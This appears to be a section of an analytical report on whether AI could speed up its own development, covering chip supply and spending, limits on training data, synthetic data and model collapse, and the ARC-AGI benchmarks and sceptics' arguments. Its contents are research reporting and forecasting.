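The supply of chips is still growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips shipped rose by about 65%, and more powerful designs accounted for the rest of the increase.

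AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In mid-2026 the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and as much computing power as roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its capital cost was $35 billion. Local opposition can stop such projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 cancellations in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion of cancelled projects over three years.

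Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, even these companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors to pay for further growth.

AI laboratories depend even more on outside money. By Epoch AI's estimate, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but investors still fund most of the laboratories' spending. Budgets therefore depend on what investors expect AI to earn later. If investors lost confidence, construction could slow even while models kept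 improving.

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, which no company can sustain for long. Its third-quarter spending was equivalent to about $40 billion a year. Four more years of such growth would raise annual spending to about $10 trillion, roughly a third of current US GDP. Cunningham and colleagues describe this limit as running out of GDP. Cheaper chips would postpone it, as would an economic boom caused by AI, if the boom came before spending reached the limit.

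### How soon new chips could help

A software explosion assumes a fixed stock of chips, but in reality companies would keep building. More chips would allow larger training runs, more experiments and more AI researchers at once. How much this helps depends on how quickly the chips arrive. Epoch AI's growth rates, including its record of the largest data centres, give a rough idea:

| Quantity | Recent growth | Time to grow tenfold |
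|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing capacity | 2.6 times a year | 2.4 years |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times a year | 1.5 years |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | doubles every 7 months | 1.9 years |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times a year | 1.7 years |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times a year | 2.1 years |

If future algorithms gain from scale as the transformer did, a tenfold larger training run would make them about 2.6 times more efficient relative to older methods, in addition to the tenfold increase in compute itself. At the current growth rate of total capacity, a tenfold increase in compute takes more than two years. In the constant-elasticity formula, the ceiling on the pace of research rises in proportion to the compute available for experiments, so a ceiling of 7.6 times today's pace would rise to about 20 times after one year of adding hardware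 at that rate and about 50 times after two.

New hardware would therefore help a slow explosion much more than a fast one. While software doubles in efficiency, total computing capacity grows 2.6-fold if the doubling takes a year, but only about 27% if it takes three months. The capacity to run AI agents is also growing faster than general computing capacity, so new hardware may add AI researchers faster than it adds compute for their experiments.

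AI could speed up the construction of hardware by bringing in revenue that pays for more chips, which then allow better AI models. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this economic feedback adds to the feedback from software. If software alone supplies about 60% of the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, as in their rough calculation, economic feedback has to supply the other 40%. They expect the wider economic effects to be slower, and factories and power stations take time to build however much money is available. The resulting acceleration would also not come from software alone.

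In May 2025, Redwood Research expected growth in compute to slow by around 2029, because of limits on either investment or chip factories. It estimated that AI chips already took up about 15% of the factories' capacity, so production of these chips can double fewer than three times before further growth requires new factories, though better designs can still get more computing power from the same factories. Redwood Research also expected progress in AI to slow perhaps two or three years after growth in compute did.

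If AI able to replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the supply of chips will probably still be growing fast, and forecasts that hold compute fixed will underestimate the available hardware. If it arrives in the 2030s, after that growth has slowed, those forecasts will be much closer to the actual supply.

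## Training data

Larger training runs need more text as well as more chips, and the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast when developers would exhaust it, and they revised the forecast in 2024. They estimated that the searchable web held about 510 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged only 10% to 40% of web text good enough for training but allowed for models learning from the same text several times, which left the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets of 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a single training run would use the whole supply in about 2028, and very probably by 2032.

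Training sets whose size is public have since grown more slowly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese company's account of its latest model, reports a training set of more than 32 trillion tokens. Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024, which implies growth of about 1.5-fold a year. From 32 trillion, a training set would reach 400 trillion in about 2029 at the old rate and about 2033 at the new one. These dates are rough because the companies with the most advanced models rarely publish the size of their training sets.

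A shortage of good training text can slow progress well before the text runs out. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson thinks limited supplies of good text already reduce the benefit of larger pretraining runs, and that progress kept its pace in 2025 because of new techniques such as reinforcement learning.

Getting more human text would not help for long. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Text from private messages and closed social networks would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, if developers could get permission to use it. Companies could also train larger models on the same text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* estimates that this could help as much as an increase in compute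 of up to a hundredfold, after which the gains would level off.

The amount of text matters much less in a software explosion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the number of tokens, so a company with a fixed stock of chips cannot keep multiplying its training data even if more text is available. Software progress reduces the need for data as well as for compute, and researchers can use the same text in every experiment. The content of the data is a harder problem than the amount.

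### Quantity, quality and coverage

Davidson distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. Developers may need more data of the same kind (quantity), better examples of skills the data already show, such as an expert's solution in place of a student's (quality), or examples of skills the data don't show at all (coverage). For instance, a company might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built one.

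Data quality and coverage overlap. *What is data quality?* (Xie, 2024) defines one source of data as better than another if a model trained on it does better at the tasks that matter, given the same model, compute and training method. By that definition, filling a gap in coverage also improves quality, and the quality of a dataset can depend on the task.

Davidson's answers depend on the stage of development:

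| Shortage | Automating AI research | The explosion itself | Use across the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Already reduces gains from pretraining | Not significant | Small, once AI learns as efficiently as people |
| Quality | Already reduces gains from pretraining | Improvement gets harder above human level | Small, for the same reason |
| Coverage | May require data for most parts of research | Human writing goes out of date as AI invents new techniques | Months of data collection, if employers cooperate |

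### Training on a model's own output

In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. But Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that repeatedly training models on their own output makes them worse. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the output becomes more uniform and less realistic with each round, an effect researchers call model collapse.

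Models trained on the output of earlier models can lose information by chance alone. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a thousand, and each new model learns only from a thousand documents generated by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those documents contains the fact, in which case no later model can learn it. Rare facts and unusual styles disappear first. Errors also build up, because each model reproduces its predecessor's mistakes and adds its own.

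Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that keeping the original human data changes the result. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average from a sample of data. If each model is trained only on the previous model's output, the expected squared error after 100 rounds is 100 times as large as after one. If each is trained on all earlier data as well, including the human data, the error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … and never exceeds 1.65 times its first-round value. Keeping all the data requires an ever larger training set, but including a fixed share of human data in every round also stops the error from growing without limit.

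Human data can prevent a model from declining, but the model needs something more to surpass its training data. One method is to keep only its successful attempts for further training. If a model solves a hard mathematics problem in 10% of its attempts, developers can let it try 100 times and train it on the ten or so correct solutions, which are better than its typical answer. Like reinforcement learning, this method requires a reliable way to check answers and at least an occasional success.

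AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned without human games. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search then used those suggestions to explore many continuations, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The network then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games, so the next search began with better suggestions. The rules determined who had won, which kept errors from building up unnoticed. Genewein and colleagues think language models could improve in a similar way, by using extra compute to improve their answers and then training on the improved versions.

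### Recent results with synthetic data

Developers now use synthetic data on a very large scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, most of them trained on 22 trillion tokens, and AI wrote about 10 trillion of the tokens used. The developers did not check most of this material. They did not compare mathematical solutions with known answers or run the generated code, because they considered variety the main constraint and strict checking would have reduced it. DeepSeek's developers, by contrast, removed mass-produced, automatically generated text from their web data to lower the risk of model collapse. Both choices make sense if the variety of the text matters more than who wrote it.

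Researchers can't tell from a finished model how much its synthetic data helped, so *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed et al., 2026) compared small language models trained with and without it. Each had only 5 billion tokens of human text. Another model of the same size, trained on that text, rewrote the documents as tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations or lists of questions and answers. Models trained on the human text alone began to get worse after three passes through it. At every size, up to 3 billion parameters, adding rewrites outperformed the best human-only run. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew eightfold.

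The rewriting model was trained on little besides the 5 billion tokens and a thousand example rewrites by a stronger model. Training on a model's own output can therefore extract more from a limited supply of text. A model can also outperform the one that wrote its training data. In another test, a 22-billion-parameter model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute.

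But the rewrites mostly restated the human text, and they helped less when that text was better. Roberts and colleagues also cite work in which purely rephrased text did worse than natural text, and in which the gains from synthetic mathematics flattened at around 300 billion tokens. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also stresses that synthetic text must stay close to its human source.

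Generating synthetic data also takes compute. Roberts and colleagues calculate that rewriting a document with a model of the same size takes two-thirds as much compute as training on the result. When 71% of the training data are rewrites, producing them takes about a third of the total compute.

### Practice tasks as data

In reinforcement learning, developers instead build an environment, which is a set of tasks with the necessary tools and a way to score attempts. The model's attempts become its training data. An environment might be a working copy of a shopping website or an exercise in rebuilding a piece of software.

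This data can be better than anything people could write. Davidson points out that experts can set problems they could not solve themselves, as long as the answers are easy to check. AI can also go beyond human examples in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, a result mathematicians had not managed to prove.

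But building environments takes skilled labour. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites the company Mechanize, where one engineer spends about a week building an environment that corrects a single observed failure. Correcting 10,000 such failures would take 1,000 engineers ten weeks, which a large company could afford. Finding the right experts may be harder. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI developers, said in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that very few people have the expertise his security tasks need, and that rushing the work would "just produce slop".

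The number of environments that developers need depends on how well skills transfer. If practice at programming also taught a model to choose good research questions, a few kinds of environment might be enough. Davidson and Reed both think transfer has been limited so far. Developers might therefore have to build environments for most parts of AI research, and Davidson accepts that this could significantly delay automating that research. AI could build more of the environments as it improved, and in AI research it could study its own failures directly.

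### How much past progress came from better data

Better data may already account for much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Qwen3, a Chinese language model, has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributed to a larger training set with far more mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge acknowledged relying on experience rather than detailed evidence, and suggested training old and new designs on both old and new data to see whether design or data made more difference.

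*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small-scale experiment. The researchers combined publicly known model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer designs 3.7-fold. Measured in doublings of compute efficiency, data supplied about two-thirds of the combined gain.

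The split between data and design gains is approximate. Changing both together raised efficiency about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying their separate gains gives 44-fold. Small models also benefit more than large ones from carefully selected data, because they have less capacity to absorb poor text. Newer designs also made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot show.

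This finding is compatible with the earlier finding that the transformer and a new balance between model size and data produced most past efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, whereas Patel's group tested how well they answered questions. Fogelson, who worked with Gundlach, has said their team does not claim that data explains the progress their experiments left unexplained. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who also credits better data, notes that some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude synthetic data.

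If two-thirds of software progress came from data, the case for an explosion depends heavily on whether data can keep improving. The central estimate of r, the returns to research, is 1.89 for language models. It would fall to about 1.3 if data contributed half as much as before, and to about 0.6, well below the threshold of one, if data stopped contributing.

Most of the datasets in the experiment were different selections from the same archive of web pages, and these selections can't keep getting better forever. But Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could be good at selecting data, since they can train small models on different selections and compare the results.

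### Data beyond human ability

Davidson accepts that forecasts of an explosion, including his own, may have been too aggressive for this reason. He uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily obtain from human experts and existing human work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build example financial models. Once AI surpasses such experts, it has to make better examples itself, perhaps by thinking for much longer about each one. Davidson expects this to slow progress only once, as AI passes the ceiling. Data in many areas are already close to the ceiling, and if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

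He also describes a "paradigm tax" on new techniques. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. They understand the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist for it. The AI researchers might then be less capable with the new design than with the transformer, and could fall behind human researchers again.

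Such inefficient learners would need a large and varied collection of explanations, code and exercises about the invention, not just a paper. AI could write this material, but doing so would take considerable compute. Better learning algorithms would reduce the compute needed and could eventually eliminate it.

People are proof that much better sample efficiency is possible. *Won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, from If Anyone Builds It, concludes that a shortage of data would slow developers only until they found more efficient methods. Finding them could still take a long time. Davidson says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved, and Reed finds the record of improvement unconvincing because so much progress came from better data.

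One reader of Davidson's article suggested that an accelerating explosion might be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people, because good judgement about experiments goes out of date as a field changes and researchers have to renew it from a small number of results. Davidson thinks AI could compensate for learning less efficiently and reach parity sooner, with constant checking to catch its mistakes. If the reader is right, developers would need a large gain in sample efficiency before the explosion, so they could not rely on the explosion to provide it.

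### If the handicap grows

Davidson mainly argues that these problems would delay an explosion but not stop progress from accelerating. Losing the supply of human examples makes the first step beyond human level harder, but makes the next step harder by about the same amount, as in the earlier example where every step took 50% longer. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

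The conclusion follows if the handicap stays the same, so the question is what happens if it grows. Suppose it multiplies the time for each doubling of software efficiency, and that this multiplier itself grows by a factor g each time. In the simple model of returns to research, each doubling then takes

g × 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates only if g is below 2^((r−1)/r), which is 1.41 when r = 2. The table shows that case, with a first doubling that would take 12 months without any handicap.

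| Effect on the time for each doubling | Successive doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Progress accelerates |
| Always 1.5 times as long | 18, 12.7, 9, 6.4 | Progress accelerates |
| 1.2 times as long, then 1.44, 1.73, … | 14.4, 12.2, 10.4, 8.8 | Progress accelerates, but less |
| 1.5 times as long, then 2.25, 3.38, … | 18, 19.1, 20.3, 21.5 | Progress slows |

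Acceleration could end even if the handicap grew much more slowly. At r = 1.2, growth of 12% per doubling is enough to end it. Even at r = 2, about 11% is enough if parallel researchers lose as much to duplicated work and shared chips as Forethought's earlier forecast assumed.

The data barrier may grow somewhat over time. The first technique AI invents may resemble the transformer closely enough for human writing to remain useful, while the tenth may have little in common with it. As Davidson says, every new technique starts without its own literature, but the older literature also helps less each time. Examples above human level could also become steadily harder to produce, if each improvement required AI to think longer than the last or if better answers were harder to check.

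Other effects would shrink the handicap. A better learning algorithm reduces the resources that every later technique needs, and AI would build up its own literature over time. Davidson also considers that data may have been getting gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling. In that case, a growing drag has already been slowing past progress and would end once AI was above the ceiling, so acceleration would be stronger than the record suggests. He thinks a single jump in difficulty is more likely.

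Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger. Davidson also assumes that steps would get shorter without the handicap, and the evidence for that comes from years when developers could buy increasingly good human data. Companies could test the assumption by recording how much compute they use to make data for each successive model and how much the data improve that model. If the same improvement took more compute each time, that would be a sign that the handicap was growing.

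### Learning to do research

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues that AI will need slow, real-world experience even to master AI research. He told Transformer that this research requires skills such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising, coordinating many projects and running enormous clusters of chips. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet, so learning more efficiently from existing data would not be enough to acquire it.

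Reed's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Even if all its employees wore cameras and explained their work, he thinks that developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, and that the first attempt to use the recordings would fail. He expects many small delays of this kind to prolong an intelligence explosion by several years.

Chip-making skills are irrelevant to an explosion that uses a fixed stock of chips. An AI company can observe the other skills in its own offices, and its computers already record much of the work. Claude Mythos Preview's success in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions suggests that models can acquire at least some research judgement from the available data.

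Reed's argument is more convincing for decisions with slow results. If a full training run takes three months, a company that does one at a time gets four results a year, however many researchers it has. Small experiments provide far more examples but cannot always show which choices will work at full scale.

AI's need for new experience could delay an explosion or limit its speed, depending on how often the need recurs. Recording today's researchers would cause a single delay. If every new generation of methods needed another three months of practice, acceleration would eventually stop. Reed gives examples of slow learning but doesn't estimate how often it would have to be repeated.

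### Work outside AI research

Reed's own essay is mainly about what happens after AI research is automated. He argues that AI would still lack the practice it needs for most other work. Code is the product of programming, so a model trained on code learns from the work itself. For most other jobs, the available text only describes the work or gives advice about it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He thinks simulations would not fill the gap, because some information, such as what customers will pay for, doesn't exist until people choose.

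Davidson replies that methods of learning transfer much better than trained models. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. An explosion could therefore produce a learning algorithm that works for most jobs, even if AI developed it entirely on digital tasks. A thousand people in each occupation could then record their work for four months, supplying more than 300 years of experience per occupation.

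Employers might refuse to share such recordings for fear of helping their competitors. Davidson expects AI companies to offer high prices, or models that only the employer can use. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion.

That estimate is plausible for jobs where people quickly learn whether they did well. It is much less plausible for running a company or planning a long medical study, because four months of recordings can't include both a decision and its results five years later, however many people are recorded.

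## Limits of the current paradigm

Davidson's answer assumes that AI will invent a much better way of learning than today's. Several prominent researchers think today's methods will stop improving before then. They usually say that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, but a software explosion depends more on the narrower questions of whether such models can automate AI research and whether they can find the methods that replace them.

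An AI could fall short of human-level intelligence and still do AI research. The work consists mostly of programming, mathematics, reading, and interpreting experiments that run on computers, so an AI that can't drive a car or run a kitchen might manage all of it. The two narrower questions can also have different answers:

| Can current methods automate AI research? | Can AI built on them find a successor? | Likely effect on a software explosion |
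|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It can start soon and continue after current methods reach their limit |
| Yes | No | It can start soon, but slows once improvements to current methods run out |
| No | Yes, with people | It starts later, after people and AI have found better methods together |
| No | No | It has to wait until people find better methods themselves |

### Extending or replacing a paradigm

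Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that the current paradigm of large pretrained transformers, even with reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools, is not enough for human-level AI. They distinguish two ways forward. "Evolutions" are additions that many researchers are already testing on the most advanced models, such as better memory or learning during use. "Paradigm shifts" are larger changes, such as an entirely new network design, reinforcement learning in place of pretraining, or chips that imitate nerve cells.

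This division depends partly on how many people work on an idea, so a topic could change category by becoming popular. A more useful test for a software explosion is how much of its existing work a company could keep. An extension builds on the pretrained network, while a replacement makes that network obsolete, along with much of the data and know-how behind it.

Reasoning models are a hard case. In 2024, OpenAI began using reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In December 2024, one of these models, o3, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles by François Chollet in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o had scored 5% in 2024. Chollet said o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that no GPT model had shown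 before (quoted in Willison, 2024).

OpenAI achieved o3's improvement by adding a training stage to a pretrained transformer, although the size of the improvement suggests a new paradigm. Larger pretraining runs did not solve such puzzles, as some critics had predicted, but a language model did, which other critics had said was impossible. How OpenAI built o3 matters more for an intelligence explosion than whether it counts as a new paradigm, because the company could use the models, data and chips it already had.

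### Learning after training

Employees keep what they learn over a year at a company, but a language model's parameters don't change while it is in use. The model can apply a new lesson only while the lesson is in its context (the text it can take into account at one time) or in files it can reread. Developers could continue to train the model, but the updates that store new knowledge also change parameters that held old knowledge. The resulting loss of earlier skills is called catastrophic forgetting.

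Notes can make up for some of this. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test of simple games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so the difference came from how much of its own thinking it could keep.

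An open model can also learn this way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test ideas about a game with a few moves at a time and record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. The agents scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card, without training on the test games.

In both cases the notes concerned the game at hand. A researcher's experience builds up over years and many projects, and much of it is hard to write down. Developers can make an AI's lessons permanent by training the next model on records of its work, so the lack of lasting learning delays each lesson until the next training run. If those runs cannot get shorter, this delay would limit the speed of progress but not stop it.

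In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), AI researcher Nathan Lambert called training models while people use them an unsolved problem. He was confident that developers would solve it, but thought the main difficulty would be control, because a model that keeps changing leaves no time for the usual safety training.

### Long tasks

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. For an even chance of completing 1,000 steps, it must get each one right 99.93% of the time. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can manage, so steady improvement in accuracy can make time horizons grow exponentially. Agents can also manage longer tasks by noticing and correcting more of their mistakes.

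Earlier models were poor at this. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts at the games and found that the models abandoned correct ideas and held on to wrong ones. They could also recognise the effect of a single move while misunderstanding the game as a whole.

Astra checked its own understanding more carefully. In one version of the test, it could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs for route-finding, combat and patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. Such checks can catch a mistake before it affects later steps, but they are harder to make in open-ended research, where agents still fail often, as OpenAI's figures for delegated tasks showed.

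### Generalisation and the benchmark record

Chollet argues that AI companies often prepare a model for a test instead of making it better at learning. In the abstract for a talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". For example, an earlier version of o3 had done well on ARC-AGI-1, but the released version scored only about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people without special training had solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2.

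But scores on the successive tests have risen quickly:

| Test | Task | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from a few pictures | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder puzzles of the same kind | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 91.25% (best competition entry, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out games without instructions | Below 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
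| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 8% (best model, early 2025) | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 this year in a competition for open systems that run without internet access. According to The Decoder, people had solved all 135 of ARC-AGI-3's games without instructions when every leading model still scored below 1%.

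In a Fast Company interview excerpted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet explained the progress on ARC-AGI-2 as "preemptive brute forcing", in which developers try to guess every possible task in advance and train for it. He expected them to do the same for ARC-AGI-3, though he thought it would be harder and more expensive. Astra had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 about six months after the test appeared.

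Preparation for similar games may explain part of Astra's result, but it doesn't explain why the model needed so few moves in an unfamiliar game. About 500 members of the public had tried the games, and ARC Prize set the human standard for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it. Astra used fewer moves than this on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it could solve the games, and acknowledged that this had not happened.

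*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the controversial higher score to OpenAI's software, which added 37 percentage points. But Astra scored 62.7% even with ARC Prize's standard software, far above the fraction of a percent that earlier models had managed. The reasoning that OpenAI's software preserved was also the model's own.

Chollet's organisation now calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not consider it human-level AI. Chollet was an early reviewer of that assessment. The games in ARC-AGI-3, the organisation's benchmark, have fixed rules and definite goals, so players can eventually be sure they have found the right answer. In the assessment, the organisation says it is exploring how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Those abilities matter more for a software explosion than the ones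 ARC-AGI-3 measures.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are harder to interpret. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full exam in early 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2% in November 2026, but the later model could use tools. Lambert had argued in Interconnects that companies treat public tests as training goals and pay for new data that look almost identical to the questions. If so, a steep rise mainly shows that a company can reach a target it has chosen. Even so, the rise rules out a limit near the early 2025 level, at least for questions with known answers.

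### Uncertainty and imitation

A good researcher needs to distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance. Suppose one idea has worked in 50 of 100 experiments, and nobody has tried another. The best guess is that each has a 50% chance of working in the next experiment. If the familiar idea works once more, its estimate rises only to 50.5%. If the new one works on its first trial, its estimate rises to 67%. Testing the new idea is therefore a much better use of scarce computing power.

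According to Genewein and colleagues, pretraining teaches this distinction poorly because the training text doesn't label which uncertainties come from chance. They suggest that this contributes to hallucinations, in which a model presents an invention as fact, and to poor decisions in risky or ambiguous situations. They think newer models have improved on all these problems, but are unsure whether the improvement will continue. Astra's success at exploring unfamiliar games also suggests improvement, but those games, unlike many machine-learning experiments, involve no randomness, so a player never has to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

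Records of other people's actions cause a different problem, because they leave out much of what those people knew. Suppose an engineer doubles the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment in training, only after a quick test shows that training is stable. If the log omits the test, a model trained on the log will associate doubling the rate with stable training. The model may then make an error that researchers call self-delusion, in which it doubles the rate without a test and treats its own decision as evidence that training is stable.

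Reinforcement learning can correct such errors because it trains the model on the results of its own actions. If the model skips the test and the run fails, it loses the reward. Developers are devoting a growing share of compute to reinforcement learning, which should reduce the problem, but only for tasks they can turn into practice environments. It is hard to build such environments for choosing research directions.

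### What the sceptics argue

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his calculation. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years and takes in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or roughly 100 terabytes. A language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion words and word pieces of about three bytes each, which is a similar amount of data. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI.

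The comparison is not strong evidence. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so 100 terabytes of visual data contain far less than 100 terabytes of new information. People blind from birth receive none of this data but can still become mathematicians or programmers. LeCun also treats 30 trillion as nearly all public text, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that there is far more.

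Yann LeCun's argument about action is stronger. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he thinks almost no AI agents can predict the consequences of what they do. He wants to build systems around a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action, so that a system could compare plans before acting. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 he called language models "completely useless" for real signals such as industrial video, and pointed to the absence of household robots and fully self-driving cars.

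Astra's results in September weaken the general form of this claim. Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan sequences of moves, which is what LeCun's definition of a world model requires. But the physical world is far less orderly than a game, so Astra's success shows little about robots.

In October, LeCun said that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are more predictable (IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026)). AI research relies heavily on both, so even if he is right that language models will never understand the physical world, it does not follow that a software explosion is impossible. The objection matters more for what AI could do after an explosion, when it would need to run factories or laboratories.

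Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to the way language models learn. Supporters of larger language models often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that benefit from more computing power eventually beat methods based on human knowledge. But in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that these models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system should learn what will happen. He thought they lacked a real goal, and so had no way to find out from experience whether they were right. In programming and mathematics, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks provides both a goal and that feedback, but it doesn't let a finished model keep learning, which Sutton also considers essential.

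Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels, but has less general ability than one who did well after 100 hours. He expected current methods to keep improving and then level off, and guessed that AI able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away.

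Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that language models get most of their ability from imitating people, whereas humans worked out science and technology without a teacher to copy. He therefore expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered learning algorithm closer to the brain's. Of these arguments, his bears most directly on an intelligence explosion, because it implies that today's AI would run out of ways to improve itself.

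These sceptics mostly agree that current methods will remain useful, but they doubt that the methods will lead to human-level intelligence. AI research may not require that level of intelligence.

### Forecasts of slower progress

Few sceptics have given dates that anyone can check yet. LeCun said in April 2026 that within five years, by 2031, researchers might at the very best be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level AI. Sutskever's range is 2030 to 2045.

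In 2025, Lambert's near-term prediction was plenty of progress but no obvious acceleration, and he thought research might even be slowing down after the first gains from reasoning models. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed counts against this. Lambert also suggested that his view would be supported if companies spent a falling share of their compute on research and a growing share on serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic still spent less than a third of its compute budget on serving customers. The trend in that share would be better evidence, but the level suggests that Anthropic expects research to keep producing gains.

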